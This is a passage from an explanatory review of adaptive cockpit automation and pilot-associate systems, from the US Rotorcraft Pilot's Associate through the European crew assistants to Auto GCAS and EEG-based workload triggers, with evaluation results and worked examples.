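That fraction is a rough impression, but it points to a problem that the fighter programme did not have. An Apache crew can change its own division of tasks in a few words. If the pilot says "I'll take the radio", the copilot knows at once, but software that cannot follow the conversation still uses the old arrangement. It may then start a radio task that the pilot is already doing. If the software takes over a task without telling the crew, each crew member may assume that the other is doing it. The small panel that displayed each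 person's inferred task, and let either pilot correct it, gave the crew a limited way to keep the software informed.

### How the software chose who would send the spot report

The helicopter had two layers of automation. The first was a package of advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment, in which each system did its own job without considering what the crew was trying to achieve. The second, the Cognitive Decision Aiding System, linked this equipment to a model of the crew's tasks. Miller gives the second layer six modules but describes them under five headings. The count comes to six if the two parts of external assessment are separate modules:

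- Data fusion combined reports from different sources into one picture.
- Battlefield assessment and target assessment, the two parts of external assessment, worked out what outside events meant for the mission.
- Internal assessment monitored the condition of the helicopter.
- A set of six planners offered suggestions on routes, survival, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance.
- The Cockpit Information Manager decided who should do each task and what each crew member's displays should show.

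The information manager module was designed to divide tasks in flight. Before a mission, a designer recorded which divisions of each task were allowed and which the pilots preferred. For the spot report, the pilots might authorise all three options: the copilot alone, the machine with the copilot's approval, or the machine alone.

Whenever the set of active tasks changed, the software chose one of the permitted ways to divide each task. It then looked up the information each person would need and assigned it to screens, symbols or sounds. Next, it estimated the workload the arrangement would give each crew member. Finally, it scored the whole arrangement on workload, the pilots' expectations, unmet information needs, and the disruption of changing the displays. If there was time, it tried other arrangements, and it used the best one it had found when time ran out. Most of these recalculations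 changed nothing the crew could see.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the choice could change during a mission. Suppose the crew prefers the copilot to send spot reports. Having the machine prepare a report for approval adds 5 penalty points, and letting the machine send it on its own adds 12. Each second of copilot work beyond 50 in the coming minute adds another point. The copilot needs 30 seconds to do the report alone, 15 seconds to check and approve one the machine has prepared, and no time if the machine sends it.

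| Who sends the report | Quiet transit (15 seconds of other work) | After contact (35 seconds) | During the attack (55 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | **0** | 15 | 35 |
| Machine, with the copilot's approval | 5 | **5** | 25 |
| Machine alone | 12 | 12 | **17** |

The software chooses the option with the lowest score, so the job passes from the copilot to both together and then to the machine. If the crew had not authorised the machine to send reports alone, the software would have kept the approval step during the attack, even though this would leave the copilot with 70 seconds of work to do in a minute. The machine can never exceed its authorisation, but a preference only affects the score, so a high enough workload can outweigh it.

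The crew controls this adaptive scheme mostly before take-off. The system calculates workload from the list of tasks rather than measuring the person, so a copilot who had slept three hours would get the same estimate as one who had slept eight.

### Eight pilots in Boeing's simulator

Boeing tested the assistant in February and March 1998 at its full-mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona. The eight pilots formed four crews, which trained and flew together as they would in a unit. Over two weeks, the pilots received an average of 13.9 hours of classroom teaching and 10.8 hours of simulator practice. People played the tactical operations centre, the friendly artillery and one to three wingmen, and sometimes sent the crew new orders during a mission.

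Every crew flew 14 short scenarios of 20 to 50 minutes, then four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, in which they had a commander's objective and could pursue it however they thought best. They flew half of the scenarios and half of the full missions with the associate, and the rest without it but with the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment. If the experimenters had compared the associate with an ordinary Apache, better sensors alone might have produced the improvement. The experimenters also varied which version crews used first in the full missions, so that practice would not favour either one.

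Average workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire was 46 out of 100 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant reduction of about a fifth. Miller also analysed the six ratings separately and found that mental demand fell significantly.

| Rating | Without the associate | With the associate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 62 | 46 | Yes |
| Physical demand | 54 | 40 | Yes |
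| Effort | 63 | 49 | Yes |
| Frustration | 53 | 46 | No |
| Own performance | 35 | 42 | No |

The pilots also rated their effectiveness at four kinds of mission task on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged more than half a point higher with the associate. This seems inconsistent with the performance rating in the table, which showed no reliable change. Miller suggests that pilots may have judged their performance against what they felt they should have achieved with the equipment they had. Both ratings are the pilots' opinions, and the developers were still analysing the objective performance data when the paper appeared.

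The test covered four ways of managing the displays: selecting pages, selecting map symbols, placing pop-up windows, and moving and zooming the map. The developers had decided beforehand that an average rating of 3.5 out of 5 would be satisfactory, and three of the four met that standard. On average, pilots said they overrode or corrected the software between "seldom" and "now and then". They had to intervene least often when it selected map symbols. Afterwards the developers set out to make window positions more predictable and to give the software finer control of the map.

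Pilots could switch off any of the display functions before or during a mission, but all eight left them all on throughout the full missions with the associate. They also rated the software as almost always predictable, which partly answers the worry that a cockpit that rearranges itself will keep surprising its crew.

The developers left dynamic task allocation out of the simulation for lack of time and money. The workload result is often relevant to arguments about adaptive automation, but it cannot show that reallocating tasks reduces workload. In this test, the machine selected display pages throughout the mission unless a pilot intervened, and only the content of the screens changed. By the definitions used here, that is closer to a static division of tasks with very responsive displays.

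The result has other limits. Four crews is a small sample, and the two members of each crew shared every mission, so their ratings were not fully independent. The pilots knew when they had the associate, and the companies that built it ran the evaluation. The test also cannot separate the effects of the display manager, data fusion and the planners, because the associate added them all at once. The result is still good evidence that trained crews found the whole package useful in realistic missions.

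### The Apache flights

The programme then installed the associate in a modified AH-64 Longbow Apache. Flight International reported on the first flight, which tested whether the new cockpit worked with the rest of the helicopter. The crew flew it forwards, sideways and backwards, at up to 155 knots. The cockpit had special controls and displays, a digital flight-control system and voice commands that the pilot activated. Boeing planned next to fly with the associate as the main mission system, and to hold full demonstrations at the Army's Yuma proving ground in January 1999.

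Miller and Dorneich report more than 90 flight tests in total and say the final series lasted twelve months. For this series they cite *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System*, a paper that Greta Robertson of Boeing presented to the American Helicopter Society in 2000. They give no workload scores, error rates or mission results from the flights. The flights still went well beyond the fighter programme, since an assistant that needed six minutes to process one minute of flight would have been useless in the air.

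There is no clear evidence that the flight demonstration included task allocation. Miller's list of changes for the demonstration covers window placement, map control and better recognition of a deliberate attack, but not the missing allocation function. Miller and Dorneich say that associate systems acted on communications, sensors, flight controls and even weapons when the operator permitted it, but they are writing about associates in general and do not connect this with the Apache flights. A machine can also operate a sensor without determining when to take over that task from the copilot. The number of flights therefore does not show how well a machine reallocates tasks.

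### Lessons from the developers

Miller and Dorneich present their lessons as personal opinions. Miller had by then worked on associate systems for 17 years and had taken part in most of the programmes they discuss, so he wrote with first-hand knowledge of the field and a stake in it.

Miller and Dorneich put most weight on keeping the pilot in charge. An associate can reduce workload only if the pilot gives up direct control of something, and pilots are least willing to do that when their lives depend on it. Many would not use an associate in realistic conditions unless they could control or at least override it. Miller and Dorneich also argue that a pilot who is responsible for the aircraft must, morally, have the final say, and that the laws of war require a human to authorise the use of force. They favour letting the pilot authorise the associate's behaviour, usually before the mission,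 and correct its understanding in flight. For example, a pilot should be able to tell it, in effect, that no attack is planned and that it should stop preparing for one.

Aircrew at the 1994 workshop had asked for much the same. They did not object to an electronic crew member as long as it never surprised them and they were always in charge. The simulator result is consistent with this, since the pilots who left every function on knew they could turn any of them off. But no crew flew a version without that option, so the test could not show how much the option mattered.

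Another lesson was that developing each module alone and joining them at the end rarely worked. Companies in different cities usually divided the work, and they were constantly tempted to build the system this way. A planner that receives false sensor tracks will recommend a bad route, and a good route does not help if it appears when the pilot has no time to read it. Task allocation is especially vulnerable because it needs a correct picture of the battlefield, a correct inference about the crew and a reasonable estimate of workload, all at once.

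An explicit model of the crew's tasks, shared by all the modules, let the developers add new equipment or tactics without redesigning everything. It also gave engineers and pilots a common vocabulary. A programmer and a pilot can go through the steps of a spot report together and agree on what the copilot needs at each one, even if they don't agree on what "helpful" software is.

Miller and Dorneich also warn against treating the interface as a minor final step. It typically took 5% or less of the development effort, yet faults anywhere in the system reached the pilot through it. Asking pilots in advance what they wanted was not enough, because their initial ideas about working with an associate often changed after even a short time with a real one.

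They are more ambivalent about treating the associate as a person. Thinking of it as one crew member with knowledge and intentions helped designers make the parts work together. But giving it a face or a character could mislead pilots into expecting abilities it did not have, and most programmes avoided this.

Several programmes discussed software that would learn an individual pilot's habits, but few had the money to build it. One exception, the Learning System for Pilot Aiding, was designed to learn new plans from examples of what pilots did. As of 2006, no one had tested whether adapting to individual pilots would bring the expected benefits.

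### What reached later aircraft

The best-documented transfer is from Pilot's Associate to the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. Taylor and Reising record that some results of Pilot's Associate went to the Army's programme, and Miller describes the helicopter system as an extension of the Air Force work. Both systems were divided into assessors, planners and an interface, and both tried to infer what the crew intended.

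At the end of the Army contract, Aviation Week reported that the Army and Boeing were passing the results on for integration into Boeing's Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle programme. The report does not show which functions the unmanned aircraft eventually used. A decade later, *A UAV Pilot's Associate* still proposed using the fighter technology to help people fly unmanned aircraft from thousands of miles away.

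Miller and Dorneich trace several later Army projects directly to the helicopter programme, including the Hunter Standoff Killer Team and the Mobile Commander's Associate. They also report that lessons, and in some cases code and algorithms, were reused in software for oil refineries and for the home care of elderly people. Miller worked on some of these projects, so the account is first-hand, but it concerns research and civilian products more than operational cockpits. They count Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip, as the most widely deployed associate, but note that its developers had little or no contact with the military programmes, so similar ideas can evidently arise independently.

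The most important claim for combat aircraft is Miller and Dorneich's 2006 statement that associate technologies were being incorporated into the F-22 Raptor, the fighter that came out of the Advanced Tactical Fighter competition. Their source is a web page of ISX Corporation, a private company, and they do not name any function that had been transferred. Lockheed led one of the two Pilot's Associate teams and later built the F-22, so some transfer is plausible, but that connection does not establish that the F-22 infers its pilot's plans, much less that it takes over tasks on its own initiative.

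## What the European crew assistants showed

Germany, Britain and France built their own crew assistants from the 1980s onwards. Like the American teams, their designers had to choose between a machine that advises the crew and one that takes over tasks. A group in Munich began with a written rule for making that choice, and its successors were still testing a version of that rule more than 25 years later.

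### Onken's rule

Reiner Onken, an engineer at the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich, reduced the many published requirements for cockpit automation to two. First, the assistant must direct the crew's attention to the task that is objectively most urgent. Second, if the crew is still overburdened, the assistant must turn the situation into one that the crew can handle normally. Gerlach and Onken set out both requirements in the 1994 workshop proceedings edited by Taylor and Reising.

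Suppose the copilot of the attack helicopter is identifying vehicles when a second threat appears behind the aircraft. Under the first requirement, the assistant points out the new threat and leaves the response to the crew. If the copilot understands the warning but doesn't have time to identify, evade and report all at the same time, the second requirement applies, and the assistant might draft the spot report or work out an escape route.

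The order follows from Onken's view of why pilots fail. Gerlach and Onken attribute about 75% of aircraft accidents to human error, and say that in most of these cases the situation had overburdened the pilots. They link this to a poor understanding of the situation, and taking work away from the crew does not correct that.

The hard part is establishing which task is "objectively" most urgent. Gerlach and Onken acknowledge that this requires the assistant to assess the situation correctly, and it may lack information that the crew has.

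### CASSY in German air traffic

Onken's group first applied the rule to civil instrument flying, in an assistant called CASSY (Cockpit Assistant System). An instruction from air traffic control shows how its parts worked together. Suppose the controller tells the crew to turn to a heading of 240 degrees:

- The pilot repeats the instruction aloud, and CASSY's speech recogniser picks up the reply.
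- The flight planner adds the turn to the route and estimates the path ahead.
- A model of the crew generates the actions that should follow, based on handbook procedures and the individual pilot's habits.
- A monitoring module compares these actions with what the aircraft is doing. If the aircraft strays too far from the plan, the module checks whether this fits a known intention, such as avoiding a thunderstorm.
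- If it fits, CASSY revises the flight plan. If it doesn't, a synthetic voice warns the crew.

Because CASSY listens to the pilot's reply, the crew doesn't have to type the controller's instruction into a computer. But a pilot who misheard 240 as 340 and repeated the wrong number would pass the error on to CASSY. A digital link from the controller would avoid this, and the team also tested a simulated one.

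In June 1994 the team flew CASSY for eleven hours in a German research aircraft, which had an experimental cockpit for one pilot in its cabin. The flights went from Braunschweig to Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hannover, where the pilots broke off their approaches and turned back. At these busy airports the team worked with real controllers handling dense traffic, which its simulator could not reproduce.

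During the flights in real traffic, CASSY processed every instruction the controllers gave and added their headings to the flight plan faster than existing flight management systems could. It also detected pilot errors, some of which the team had provoked. Gerlach and Onken say that wrong warnings were infrequent and never critical, but they give no counts of correct, false or missed warnings, so the flights don't provide an error rate.

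CASSY had no authority to make final decisions. It prepared flight plans for the crew to accept or modify, and it changed aircraft settings or looked up data when the crew asked. A pilot too busy to read a proposal would therefore have got only part of the relief called for in Onken's second requirement.

### CAMA and the transport mission

The German defence ministry then funded a military version, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA). *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes a typical CAMA mission. The crew flies through ordinary airspace, enters hostile territory through a corridor, drops its load after a low-level flight and leaves through another corridor. The corridors limit when and where the crew can fly, and the threats can change on the way.

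CAMA kept CASSY's comparison of expected and actual pilot behaviour and added functions for tactical flying:

- Situation interpretation combined data on weather, terrain, other aircraft, threats and the aircraft's own condition. Computer vision could help find landing strips and obstacles on them in poor visibility.
- Conflict detection warned of nearby aircraft and checked whether any manoeuvre the aircraft could perform would still clear the ground. For terrain conflicts, it also generated an escape path.
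- A mission planner produced a complete flight plan from take-off to landing and revised it when orders changed.
- A low-altitude planner searched for the route with the best chance of survival, using terrain to hide the aircraft from hostile radar. It took only a few seconds.
- A dialogue manager handled speech, touch screens and ordinary switches, and chose how to present messages.

In November 1997 and May 1998, ten German Air Force transport pilots flew full missions with CAMA in the Munich simulator. Each flew the mission three times after little training. To create a realistic workload, the experimenters added crossing traffic, bad weather, new missile sites, a changed exit corridor and a diversion to another destination.

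The pilots rated CAMA on seven-point scales, and Lenz and Onken conclude from these opinions that it increased flight safety, mission efficiency and the chance of survival. They do not compare the results with unaided missions, so they cannot show how much CAMA contributed to a good outcome.

CAMA flew in March 2000 aboard ATTAS, a research aircraft of the German aerospace centre DLR. Experienced air force transport pilots flew ordinary instrument routes and low-level segments. Lenz and Onken call the flights successful but give no figures for warnings, errors or workload.

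CAMA could also move the simulator's throttles, flaps, landing gear and other controls, but only when the pilot asked. It helped most with planning, where it did the calculations and the pilot accepted, changed or rejected the result. This saves time when a new missile site blocks the route, because working out a safe low-level path by hand takes far longer than the few seconds CAMA needed.

### Britain's Cognitive Cockpit

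In tests reported in the 1994 proceedings, nine British aircrew flew simulated ground-attack missions with the Mission Management Aid, an assistant for attack aircraft. The aircrew were concerned about how the assistant performed critical tasks such as choosing defensive measures and aiming weapons automatically.

The Cognitive Cockpit, a later three-year project for the Ministry of Defence, used defensive measures as one of its main examples. In *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, Taylor, Brown and Dickson connect the project with an older proposal for a "safety net" that would take control when a fast-jet pilot lost consciousness or became disoriented. Aircrew had given that idea guarded support, but overriding the pilot "proved hard to sell". The new project therefore had to find a way for the machine to act while leaving the pilot in authority.

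It had three parts. The Cognition Monitor estimated the pilot's state from body signals, eye movements, use of the controls and the flight situation. The Situation Assessment Support System tracked the aircraft, the threats and the mission's progress, and recommended actions. The Tasking Interface Manager combined their results with the mission plan, managed the displays and adjusted how much of each task the computer did.

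The third part used a scheme called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). It has six levels, several named after ways one army unit can support another. The example in the table is the release of chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that can mislead a missile.

| Level | Name | Who does what when a missile threatens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | The pilot decides to release chaff and does it without help |
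| 1 | At call | The computer gives advice on chaff only if the pilot asks |
| 2 | Advisory | The computer recommends chaff, and the pilot releases it |
| 3 | In support | The computer recommends chaff and releases it if the pilot authorises this |
| 4 | Direct support | The computer announces the release and carries it out unless the pilot cancels |
| 5 | Automatic | The computer releases chaff by itself, and the pilot can interrupt |

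Levels 3 and 4 correspond to levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Moving from the lower level to the higher one means the system treats a pilot's silence as consent instead of refusal. A pilot under fire can more easily remember what each level means when there are fewer of them.

Before take-off, the pilot makes what the designers call a contract for each task. It sets a normal level, the other levels the computer may use and the conditions for changing between them. The pilot can also change levels in flight by voice, touch screen or buttons on the stick and throttle.

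In the example that Taylor and colleagues give, chaff release is normally at level 5. If less than 30% of the chaff remains, the contract allows a move to level 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. When supplies are low, an unnecessary release wastes a larger share of what remains, so it makes sense to give the pilot more say. This change doesn't depend on workload, and a system that responded only to an overloaded pilot would be more likely to raise the level of automation.

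The team demonstrated the system at Farnborough on 23 March 2001. A test pilot, Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, repeatedly flew a simulated mission in which a lone fighter faced missile attacks on its way home from a raid. A fuel leak then forced it to find a new route. The designers meant the scenario to defeat a pilot without adaptive help, but Taylor and colleagues report no unaided runs to confirm this, and no measurements of workload or survival. The demonstration showed that the parts could work together for one expert pilot.

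### A proposal for disoriented pilots

Taylor and colleagues then extended the scenario, on paper only, to spatial disorientation, in which a pilot has a false sense of the aircraft's position, motion or attitude. They cite a study that linked it to 20.2% of the US Air Force's most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000. Pilots who don't realise something is wrong will not ask for help, so spatial disorientation is one of the better arguments for letting the machine start a change.

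In one example, the pilot is studying a new route and does not respond to advice to drop the empty fuel tanks. The aircraft begins to lose height. The software raises the flight-control task from level 1 to level 2 and tells the pilot to check the altitude. It also raises ground-collision avoidance from 2 to 3, and electronic countermeasures and flares from 3 to 4. It lowers missile-avoidance manoeuvres from 3 to 2 because they would burn fuel the aircraft cannot spare.

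The proposed amount of help depends on the kind of disorientation. A pilot who is unaware of it gets level 2 help, with warnings and advice on flight control. A pilot who is aware of it and trying to cope gets level 3. A pilot who is aware of it but cannot overcome it gets level 4, where the computer recovers the aircraft unless the pilot cancels.

This proposal has two weaknesses. First, Taylor and colleagues expect the Cognition Monitor to give only weak signs when pilots are unaware of being disoriented, since a relaxed pilot's body signals look normal. In this case, which is the most dangerous, the software would have to rely mainly on the aircraft's attitude, height and flight path, which might not show whether the pilot had chosen to descend. Second, Level 4 lets a badly disoriented pilot cancel the correct recovery. Full automation would prevent that, but it would bring back the override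 that pilots had resisted.

### Why Copilote Electronique stayed close to planning

France's Copilote Electronique began in 1986 as a defence-ministry project for single-seat combat aircraft, intended for use around 2010. In the 1994 proceedings, Joubert and colleagues describe a three-year development phase that had just started, for a future version of the Rafale fighter. It involved five companies and an aerospace-medicine institute, IMASSA.

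The assistant would assess the state of the aircraft, the mission, and air and ground threats, then use these assessments to make plans. It would select the most important information and offer the pilot a short list of actions. After the pilot chose an action, the assistant would check the consequences before carrying it out. In a missile attack, for example, it might offer a turn behind a ridge or a climb with countermeasures, then check whether the chosen escape left enough fuel to reach the target.

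Joubert and colleagues describe the assistant as high-level dialogue between pilot and machine, and say it was far from replacing the pilot. They note that air forces at the time required designers to rely on the pilot's judgement for critical decisions about uncertain tactical matters. That requirement left more room for software that prepares choices than for software that makes them.

Research by IMASSA with Mirage F1 reconnaissance pilots supported the same conclusion. Pilots organised their work differently, and their knowledge of their own skills affected how they planned missions and reacted in flight. They often settled for a less than ideal response because it took less mental effort. An assistant that always proposed the mathematically best plan could therefore recommend something the pilot had no time to understand. Under the resulting design rules, the assistant should plan ahead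 using "what if" questions, adapt to each pilot's skills and work within its own limits.

The test conditions also suited planning. The team intended to demonstrate strike and escort missions in a ground simulation without strict time limits. Such a test can demonstrate a planner's value, but software that releases chaff against an approaching missile has to act in time. Joubert and colleagues wrote at the start of this work, so their account explains the French design but not how well it performed.

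### The Munich helicopter simulator

The best-documented European test of a machine that takes over tasks came from Onken's former university. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an assistant for a two-seat transport helicopter whose crew also directs several reconnaissance drones. One pilot flies while the other, the commander, plans the mission and sends the drones ahead to inspect the route. This leaves the commander less attention for the helicopter and gives the flying pilot more to do.

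By this time Onken's rule had a third step. If the crew cannot do a task and failure would be too damaging, the assistant takes the task over as a last resort. Otherwise it leaves the crew to work undisturbed for as long as possible.

To apply the rule, the assistant has to estimate what each pilot is doing. It compares the pilot's button presses, control movements, speech and gaze with a stored model of all the crew's tasks. For example, if the pilot looks at the helicopter symbol on the map while making take-off control movements, the software classifies the pilot as flying the take-off and checking the position at the same time.

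Each task in the model has eight numbers for the demands it makes on the pilot. Four describe taking in information, by eye or ear and in spatial or verbal form. Two describe spatial and verbal thinking, and the last two describe responding by hand and by voice. The assistant adds up the demands of simultaneous tasks and uses a matrix from Christopher Wickens's theory of multiple resources to account for conflicts between them.

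A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the conflicts matter. Suppose a take-off has a total demand of 8, while reading the map and answering the radio each have a demand of 6. Adding either task to the take-off brings the total to 14. But the take-off and the map both require spatial vision and spatial thinking. If each shared demand adds 4 points, the total with the map rises to 22, while the total with the radio stays at 14. With a limit of 18, only reading the map during take-off counts as an overload. The assistant can also identify the cause and look for a way to reduce the visual demand on the pilot.

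The software makes the same calculation for the coming minutes by breaking the mission plan into small tasks and placing them on a timeline. It looks for three triggers: a task the crew has neglected, a present or predicted workload peak, and a critical event such as a system failure or new threat. If the crew is not already dealing with the problem, it simulates whether the crew could add the necessary work to its current tasks. The response then escalates:

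1. If the crew could cope, the assistant gives a hint. A message appears on the display, with the relevant objects highlighted.
2. If the crew is overloaded or would become so, the assistant simplifies the work. It may add a button that carries out its proposed solution, or raise the level of automation for a task.
3. If the crew cannot cope and the risk is high or extreme, the assistant takes over the task. A synthetic voice announces this, and the task appears in a list on the display.

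### Two interventions and 45 ratings

Trained military helicopter pilots flew complex missions in the simulator. Brand and Schulte do not say how many crews took part. They describe two interventions at length.

In the first, the commander was busy with one drone's reconnaissance and forgot to order another drone to inspect the next part of the route. The assistant predicted a workload peak and raised the automation level of the mission planner, which proposed the missing order. Because the matter was urgent, the assistant accepted the proposal without waiting for the commander, who later rated the help very useful.

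In the second, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached. The pilot, who had to exceed the normal power limit and prepare for a sharp turn, had not finished the after-take-off checklist. The checklist included switching on the helicopter's electronic defences, so the assistant completed it. The pilot rated the intervention 6 out of 7 for support and for timing, and 5 for how clear its strategy was.

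Brand and Schulte then examined 45 interventions with the crews.

| Judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| The pilot felt supported | 84% |
| The type of help was clear to the pilot | 78% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| The pilot had enough time to solve the problem | 67% |
| The assistant took away too much work | 11% |
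| The assistant gave too little support | 14% |

These are good ratings for software that intervened in 37 kinds of task. The gap between the first and fourth rows is more troubling, because pilots judged the type of help suitable in about 42 cases but clear in only about 35. In at least seven cases, then, they approved of a type of help they had not clearly understood. Approval after a good result does not meet Billings's requirement that pilots be able to predict what their automation will do.

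Brand and Schulte also report that the assistant saved the helicopter several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown. This is more persuasive than a favourable rating, because the assistant corrected a specific, dangerous omission. But nobody flew the missions without the assistant, and a pilot who expects it to catch forgotten tasks may check less carefully. The study therefore cannot show how many accidents the assistant prevented overall. Brand and Schulte call their approach exploratory and acknowledge that the sample was small and the missions were hard to repeat exactly.

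### Who could start a handover

The European assistants differ most clearly in who may start a handover.

| Assistant | Who may start a handover | Where its results come from |
|---|---|---|
| CASSY | The crew, after a warning or proposal from the software | Simulator and eleven hours of flight |
| CAMA | The crew, after a warning or proposal from the software | Simulator, then flights in 2000 |
| Cognitive Cockpit | The pilot, or the software under rules the pilot has agreed | Simulated missions |
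| Copilote Electronique | The pilot, by choosing from proposed actions | Ground simulation planned in 1994, no results reported |
| Munich helicopter assistant | The crew or the software, which may take over when the crew is overloaded and the risk is high | Simulator |

The two assistants that produced flight results left handovers to the crew. All the evidence for letting software start handovers comes from simulation. Brand and Schulte explain that installing their assistant in a real aircraft would take a lot of time and money, or might be impossible because of certification rules.

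The Cognitive Cockpit and the Munich helicopter both let software start a handover, but they obtain the crew's consent differently. In the British Cognitive Cockpit, the pilot agrees to specific changes for each task before take-off and can inspect the conditions later. In the Munich helicopter, the software follows a general rule and calculates during the flight whether the crew is overloaded and how serious the risk is. This can cover situations nobody listed in advance, but it gives the crew less warning of what the machine will do. Brand and Schulte suggest making the assistant more transparent by announcing the division of tasks beforehand, which would bring it closer to the British contracts.

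## Can a machine tell when the crew needs help?

A crew may agree in advance that the software can take over the spot report, but the software must still detect when to do so. The trigger could be an event outside the cockpit, a drop in the pilot's performance, a signal from the pilot's body, or a model's forecast of a busy period. Some of these triggers give much earlier warning than others, and some detect only the circumstances in which crews usually need help.

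### Pulling up at the last moment

The clearest example of an event trigger in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on the F-16 fighter. The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and projects its flight path over that map (Niedober et al., 2014). The FAA VAIL Project divides such systems into a monitor, which compares the predicted path with the height of the ground, and a controller, which flies the aircraft away from the ground. The F-16's controller rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

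The system has to act while a pull-up can still clear the ground. Over flat terrain, the time left is

time to avoid = (height − height lost in the recovery − safety margin) ÷ rate of descent.

Suppose an aircraft dives at 30 degrees and 400 knots, losing about 103 metres of height a second. Rolling level and pulling up would use about 250 metres, and the safety margin is 50 metres, so the system takes over at 300 metres, slightly less than three seconds before the aircraft would have hit the ground. The pilot has five seconds left to act at a height of 815 metres and one second at 400 metres.

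To warn the pilot, two chevrons typically appear on the head-up display about five seconds before the pull-up and move towards each other. If the pilot does nothing, the chevrons meet and the aircraft pulls up automatically. By then, a conscious pilot who knew where the ground was would have reacted. A test pilot who worked on the system told Aviation Today (2018) that extensive testing had put this limit at 1.5 seconds.

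The designers make the system wait this long because they rank avoiding nuisance activations above saving the aircraft, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, and if the system kept interrupting their attacks, they might switch it off and lose its protection. Under the strict test in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025), an activation is justified only if at least one control then reaches its maximum allowed value before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. If a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough, the system acted too early.

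*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* reports that test pilots' trust in the F-16 system depended partly on whether it avoided unnecessary activations and partly on whether it pulled up the way they would have. Unnecessary activations are difficult to prevent, and one version for light aircraft had them on more than 30% of flights, especially around airports, where pilots have good reason to fly low.

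Because the system acts so late, the pilot has little time to intervene. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* quotes a member of the test programme who said that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The designers therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during the pull-up. The pilot can still pull harder, or cancel the manoeuvre with a switch or a firm push on the stick.

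The software returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. It has no information about what the pilot wants to do next, so it has no basis for continuing to fly. But this works only if the pilot can take over. Popular Science reports two cases over a Nevada range in which pilots lost consciousness under high g-forces. The system pulled up at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft.

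The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* lists 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The counts probably differ because they cover different dates and aircraft types. The laboratory says that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. If so, it could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths, although this estimate relies on figures from the organisation that developed the system.

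### What an event leaves out

Auto GCAS works without any information about the pilot. It responds the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or staring at a target, because all three need the same pull-up. A copilot's overload has no clear threshold. A radar warning could prompt the software to draft a spot report when the copilot has plenty of time to write it, while a copilot who is falling behind on a dozen small jobs might not set off any event trigger.

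Prinzel describes a 1985 system that changed its automation mode when it detected critical events, such as emergencies. He considers this approach perhaps the most accessible with the technology of the time, but also reports the criticism that such systems are poorly connected to the operator's workload or performance.

### Errors and stick movements

Software can also watch for signs that the crew's work is getting worse, such as a helicopter drifting from its assigned height or an unanswered radio call. The weakness of this method is that it is "entirely reactive", a phrase Prinzel quotes from the psychologist Mark Scerbo. If the first sign of overload is a missed threat warning, the software can step in only after the crew has missed it.

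People can also hide a rising workload by trying harder. *One size does not fit all* (2025), a study from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, notes that performance may stay stable while workload changes. One way to detect the change is to measure performance on a less important task, which people tend to neglect first. Prinzel and colleagues used such a measure in 2002 to trigger help for air traffic controllers. In a cockpit, this would work best with a minor task that the crew already has, since adding one would increase the workload.

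A pilot's control movements may give earlier warning. Godfroy-Cooper and colleagues include a measure called control attack, which is the peak speed of a control movement divided by its size. A 2-centimetre stick movement that peaks at 4 centimetres a second has a value of 2 per second, while a half-centimetre correction that peaks at 3 centimetres a second has a value of 6 per second. The researchers add the values for four controls over a ten-second window. A pilot struggling to hold a hover might make many quick, small corrections before the helicopter drifts noticeably.

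But gusts can cause the same corrections, and pilots differ in how they handle the controls. The pilot also stops moving the stick when the machine takes over the flying, so the measure could help the software decide when to take the task but not when to return it.

### Brain waves in a control loop

Body signals might reveal a change in the pilot before any error occurs, and they remain available when the machine is flying. The best-known early attempt to use them in adaptive automation came from NASA. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography, or EEG. They tested several indices of how engaged a person was with a task, including

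engagement = beta ÷ (alpha + theta).

Each term is the strength of the EEG signal in one frequency band. In the Army's version, theta covers 4 to 8 cycles a second, alpha 9 to 13 and beta 14 to 30. Beta tends to be stronger when people are alert, and alpha and theta when they are relaxed or drowsy. If beta is 6, alpha 8 and theta 4, the index is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. If beta then falls to 4 and alpha rises to 12, the index drops to 0.25.

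The NASA system used the engagement index to decide whether the person or the machine should do a tracking task. Under one rule, it gave the task to the person when engagement fell and automated it when engagement rose. Under the opposite rule, it automated the task when engagement fell. Doing the task raises engagement and watching the machine lowers it, so if an index follows engagement, the first rule should switch modes often and the opposite rule should switch less. The ratio of beta to alpha plus theta showed this difference best.

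In a later experiment by Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues (2000), people performed either one task or three while the same index controlled the automation. This feedback loop could regulate their engagement, and it also affected their performance and reported workload as the number of tasks rose.

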